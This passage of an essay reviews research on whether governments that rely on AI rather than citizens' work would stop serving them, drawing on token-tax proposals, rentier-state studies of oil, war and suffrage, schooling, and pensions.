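Irwin and colleagues accept that governments could lose their incentive to look after citizens, and conclude that governments should pass taxes on AI before this happens. They propose a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and produce, and companies commonly charge customers by the token. Under the tax, companies would owe the government a percentage of what they charge.

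Cloud computing firms, which run the models, would check how many tokens AI companies had sold, first by auditing token counts without looking inside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard charge based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model directly. The government would collect the tax where customers use AI, not where the computers are, so countries without data centres would also receive revenue. This should also reduce AI companies' leverage, because they could not avoid the tax by moving a data centre abroad, though they could still threaten to stop serving a country. Irwin and colleagues leave the problem of models that people run on their own machines for further research.

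Their proposal has a weakness as a response to lost jobs. To avoid discouraging investment, they would tax AI services sold to consumers but exempt those sold to businesses. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no token tax on the AI's work, even though the government would lose the accountants' income tax and social security contributions.

Taxing consumers has one political advantage. As long as people buy most AI services, a government that relies on this tax has a reason to want them to have money to spend. Korinek and Lockwood, whose analysis Irwin and colleagues follow, expect people to remain the main consumers during an early stage of automation. In a later, more extreme stage, AI systems would consume most resources as well as produce them. But even in the early stage, if people's income came mainly from government payments, the government would be taxing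 money it had just handed out, so citizens could not threaten its finances by refusing to spend it.

Early legislation could still help. Voters have more leverage now than they would after widespread automation, and people tend to defend benefits they already receive. Przeworski and Wallerstein's work on anticipated taxes suggests another advantage, since once a stable tax is in place, investors have no reason to delay projects while they wait for it. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the revenue for itself. A successful tax on AI would also make the state less dependent on workers' taxes, which is the change Kulveit and colleagues fear.

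A public fund has similar limits. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a levy on the value that AI and robots add to a firm's output, with lower rates for firms that retrain workers or create new kinds of jobs. Companies that receive major public grants, computing power or contracts would also hand over 1% to 5% of their equity. Part of the money would go into a public fund that pays every citizen a dividend, and part would reduce payroll taxes. Lower payroll taxes might keep more people in work and so preserve some of their leverage. But the government would collect less from each worker, and citizens who received the dividend would have nothing to withhold if the government stopped paying it.

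### Giving citizens something to withhold

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that governments could distribute wealth and later withhold it. They suggest that states also distribute power, by giving each person a unique digital key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that person could activate the portion or lease it to others. They compare this control with workers' present ability to withhold their labour.

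In the revenue example, the keys would have to control enough computing power to matter. If citizens could withhold a tenth of that power, it would need to generate at least 40 of the government's 100 in revenue to protect a concession costing 4. If they could withhold half, it would need to generate at least 8. Switching off a computer takes less effort than organising a strike, and each person could do it alone. But someone with no wages would depend on the rent from leasing out their key and could not afford to go without it for long. The country would also have to keep adding new computers to the scheme, or the citizens' share would shrink as the total grew.

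A key is also easier to take away than the ability to work. A government can punish people who refuse to work, but it cannot remove a nurse's skills and give them to somebody else. It could cancel a key, change the software that checks it or build new data centres that need no keys. If a rival state were using all of its computers while citizens at home kept some of theirs switched off, the government would have a strong excuse to override the keys. Courts, technicians and security forces would therefore need to protect the scheme, and the government would have to be unable to replace them with obedient AI. With that protection, the scheme could give citizens some leverage, which neither a tax nor a dividend does.

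## Whether states that need citizens less have served them less

Oil states are the closest historical example of governments that can fund themselves without most of their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence and cite *The Rentier State*, a 1987 collection edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. In Beblawi's definition, a rentier state lives mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that comes from foreigners, goes directly to the government and takes few people to produce. Luciani argued that a government with enough of this income taxes people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in how it governs.

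The theory grew out of research on the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian, so researchers had few democracies to compare. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested it on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the state's oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. An increase of one standard deviation in oil exports was associated with a drop of 0.49 points over five years. For a state that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995, the drop was 1.5 points.

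Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers. Ross also found that states were more democratic if they raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales, though this link disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. Oil may protect rulers in other ways, for instance by paying for patronage. Patronage fits less well with the idea that rulers stop depending on citizens, since a ruler who buys support evidently still needs it.

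Ross's main result relies heavily on comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways besides oil. He reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this their central objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they found no sign that resource wealth held democracy back in the long run. More resource income went with less democracy in eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined closely, and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

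In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and argued that most of it comes from a time when oil could not have had this effect. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the oil fields or negotiated better contracts. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

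Andersen and Ross still find an effect when they compare each country with itself over time, but its size depends on when they assume the change happened. On a 100-point democracy scale, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the score over five years by 1 point if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984. The timing is good evidence for rentier-state theory, because the effect appears only after governments started receiving the money. But they admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

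### Norway and Oman

Oil producers on average also became more democratic after the 1970s, but more slowly than other countries. Andersen and Ross point to studies in which oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no average effect on existing democracies. This difference matters for the argument about AI because the question in the United States, which already holds competitive elections, is whether democracy would survive, while the question in China is whether it could begin.

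Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived the discovery of oil. Before the discovery, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a working legal system. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays applying rentier-state theory to AI, puts Norway's oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. It also cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies beforehand did not.

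So a democracy can receive an enormous outside income without its politicians abandoning the voters. But Norway's oil money, like the extra AI income in the earlier revenue example, added to the revenue from people's work without replacing it. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still staff the police, the courts and the army. Norway therefore cannot show whether elections alone would keep politicians serving the voters in a country that no longer needed its workers.

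Democracy scores also don't measure how well people live. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both are autocracies, and each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power in 1970.

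On this account, Omanis had leverage even though the government hardly needed their taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* objects that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt less of a threat. This may well be right about the future, but Oman is still evidence against the simple claim that a government has no reason to spend money on people if it doesn't need theirs.

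### Taxes and consent

Rentier-state theory is roughly the reverse of an older account of how European states developed. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who were constantly at war needed money, supplies and men. Their subjects resisted, so rulers often had to bargain, and this gave subjects rights and institutions for making claims on the state. In the Dutch Republic, rulers had to deal with rich merchants, while in Russia the tsars had less commercial wealth to draw on, so they relied more on force and helped landlords keep peasants in serfdom.

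Russia is a problem for any simple version of the dependence argument, because the tsars needed peasants at least as much as the Dutch needed merchants. Serfs could withhold little, so the tsars' need for them was a reason to stop them from leaving rather than to bargain with them. Tilly thought that many newer states had bargained less with their own people because they got weapons and military aid from foreign powers. Those states may be a closer parallel to states that rely on AI than early modern European states are.

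Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why even a powerful ruler may prefer consent. Checking every taxpayer and forcing each one to pay is expensive. People pay more readily if they trust the government to keep its promises and believe that others are paying too. Levi calls this "quasi-voluntary" compliance, because those who refuse still risk punishment. A government that keeps its promises can therefore spend less on collecting taxes. AI could weaken this incentive even while most people still have jobs, because better monitoring would make it cheaper to force people to pay.

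These accounts are hard to test on European history, where war, trade and politics all changed together. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) used an experiment instead. In 2016, a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo began a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city where almost nobody paid the tax. The government randomised the campaign across 356 neighbourhoods. In those selected, collectors went door to door, registered owners and asked for the tax, and 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the selected neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income.

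Owners who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who had only registered. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because people who have not yet paid can hold out for something in return. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" But some people took part after paying, when they could no longer threaten not to pay, so bargaining is probably not the whole explanation. The campaign also convinced residents that the government was more capable than they had thought, which may have made taking part seem more worthwhile.

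Weigel measured what citizens did and believed, but not whether officials treated them better. ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, notes that 75% of the people at the town hall meetings were men, and asks whether less visible taxes, such as those included in shop prices, have a weaker effect. The experiment also introduced a tax to people who had never paid one, whereas people who have voted all their lives might not lose interest in politics if their income tax disappeared.

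### Soldiers and the vote

Many countries extended the vote during or soon after major wars. Austria adopted universal suffrage in 1918, Germany in 1919 and Italy in 1946. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, offer a formal model of why an elite would agree to this. An elite that conscripts ordinary people needs them to fight hard, but cannot fully check whether they do. It can promise to share its wealth with them, but once peace comes it will be tempted to break the promise. In simplified form, the elite keeps its word only if

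chance of another war × what the elite would lose by defeat > cost of sharing

Giving soldiers the vote solves this problem, because voters can make the government share wealth even after the danger has passed. If the foreign threat is very great, soldiers can believe the elite's promise to share wealth even without the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni use their theory to explain why Germany built a welfare state before it became a democracy. If the threat is slight, the elite offers nothing. Soldiers are therefore most likely to get the vote when the threat is moderate.

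Ticchi and Vindigni list Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries that extended the vote around the First World War. All four were neutral, so fighting cannot explain these cases, though fear of war might. Ticchi and Vindigni support the model with historical examples, not a statistical test, and they limit it to mass armies of conscripts.

Mass armies depended on technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies became much larger from 1859, when railways first played a significant part in a war, because trains could carry and feed far more soldiers. They became smaller from about 1970, as cruise missiles let states strike precisely from a distance. Onorato and colleagues found no significant increase in army size across the great powers after 1789, although many scholars credit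 the French Revolution with creating the mass army.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arise and last, and asks how automation might affect them. He cites a study by Onorato and colleagues for the claim that leaders could raise large armies more easily when they extended political rights. But the main results of that study concern the size of armies, not political rights.

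The decline of mass armies offers a rough test of whether the vote survives once states need fewer soldiers. If citizens had kept the vote only because they might have to fight, it should have become less secure after 1970. Instead, many dictatorships became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, and the established Western democracies kept universal suffrage. Ticchi and Vindigni's model would predict this, since in it soldiers value the vote because it outlasts the need for them. However, all these governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, and they still had human soldiers, though fewer.

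### Why states built schools

Kulveit and colleagues say that states invested in public education because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and they cite *Education or Indoctrination?*, a 2022 study by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But the study instead traces mass primary schooling in Europe and Latin America to rulers' wish for order after internal conflict. Chile's government, for example, expanded primary schooling after the civil war of 1859. Rulers hoped schools would make another rebellion less likely by teaching the children of the poor to obey.

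Von Knebel raises a separate doubt about the skills explanation. Schooling might take decades to benefit employers, and the gains would be spread across many of them, so no single factory owner had much reason to support it. A government could plan further ahead, but Prussia ordered compulsory schooling in 1763, well before it had much industry.

Dependence still plays a part in Paglayan's account, because a ruler who builds schools to prevent revolt is responding to people's power to revolt. But the ruler is also trying to reduce that power. Early mass schooling is therefore weak evidence that states serve people's interests because they need those people, even though many children learned to read as a result.

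The two explanations also lead to different expectations about AI. Automation would remove the economic reason to fund schools, but governments that fund schools to keep order might keep them open, or give every child an AI tutor, and use either to teach loyalty. The need for skilled workers may still explain later spending on universities and technical training. Kulveit and colleagues think autocrats' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later. If so, the need for skilled workers led those governments to give people more power than they intended.

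### Pensioners

Pensioners are a hard case for the dependence argument, because their treatment would be difficult to explain if governments served people only in return for their work. Pensions are the largest item of social spending in most rich democracies. Under a policy Britain adopted in 2010, the state pension normally rises each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Politicians court pensioners for their votes, and older people tend to vote at higher rates than younger ones.

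Supporters of the dependence argument can reply that pensioners live among workers and voters whom the state still needs. Most workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger people who can strike or avoid tax, and by Levi's reasoning it would also give all taxpayers a reason to distrust its promises. It would also be taking pensions from the parents of the officials and soldiers it needed to deal with the protests.

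This reply is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, because almost every group without jobs has relatives who work. Ageing countries offer a partial test. Nearly 30% of Japan's population is 65 or older, and politicians there have kept courting older voters as the number of workers per pensioner has fallen. This shows that a vote can be worth a lot to someone whose work the state does not need. But Japan still depends on its remaining workers, so its experience cannot establish what votes would be worth if almost everyone were in a pensioner's economic position.

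### From oil states to AI

Von Knebel treats the survival of democracy as a separate question from its origins. Like Duvenaud, he thinks democracies have lasted partly because they compete well with dictatorships, an advantage that AI could reduce. He cites a finding by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20%. Democracies have also tended to win their wars and to handle information better than centralised governments such as the Soviet Union, though AI could help central planners process far more information.

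The evidence for this advantage is mixed. Von Knebel reports one study of 132 countries in which autocracies were less innovative, and others that found no such link. He also cites research that qualifies Boix's reassuring evidence about rich democracies. In that research, economic development made democracies less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but did not protect them once the slide had begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that started sliding avoided a breakdown.

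*The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI would affect governments more strongly than oil has. Oil can run out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to manage the oil income. The essays predict that neither limit will apply to AI. They suggest that a large rise in the share of state revenue from corporate taxes, with a fall in income tax, would be a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

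Iran shows how much an oil state can still depend on people. The shah spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military. But oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which ended his government's hold on power. This is consistent with Ross's figures, in which oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not employ a larger share of their workforce in them. Because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, their record may understate what a government could do with automated ones.

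In other respects, the record of oil states may overstate the danger. Ross estimated that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Many of the countries leading in AI are far richer than that. Andersen and Ross also found the harm only after governments had taken control of the oil profits, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. If those companies kept most of the profits, the government would lack a rentier state's independent income and would still need whatever taxes its citizens could pay.
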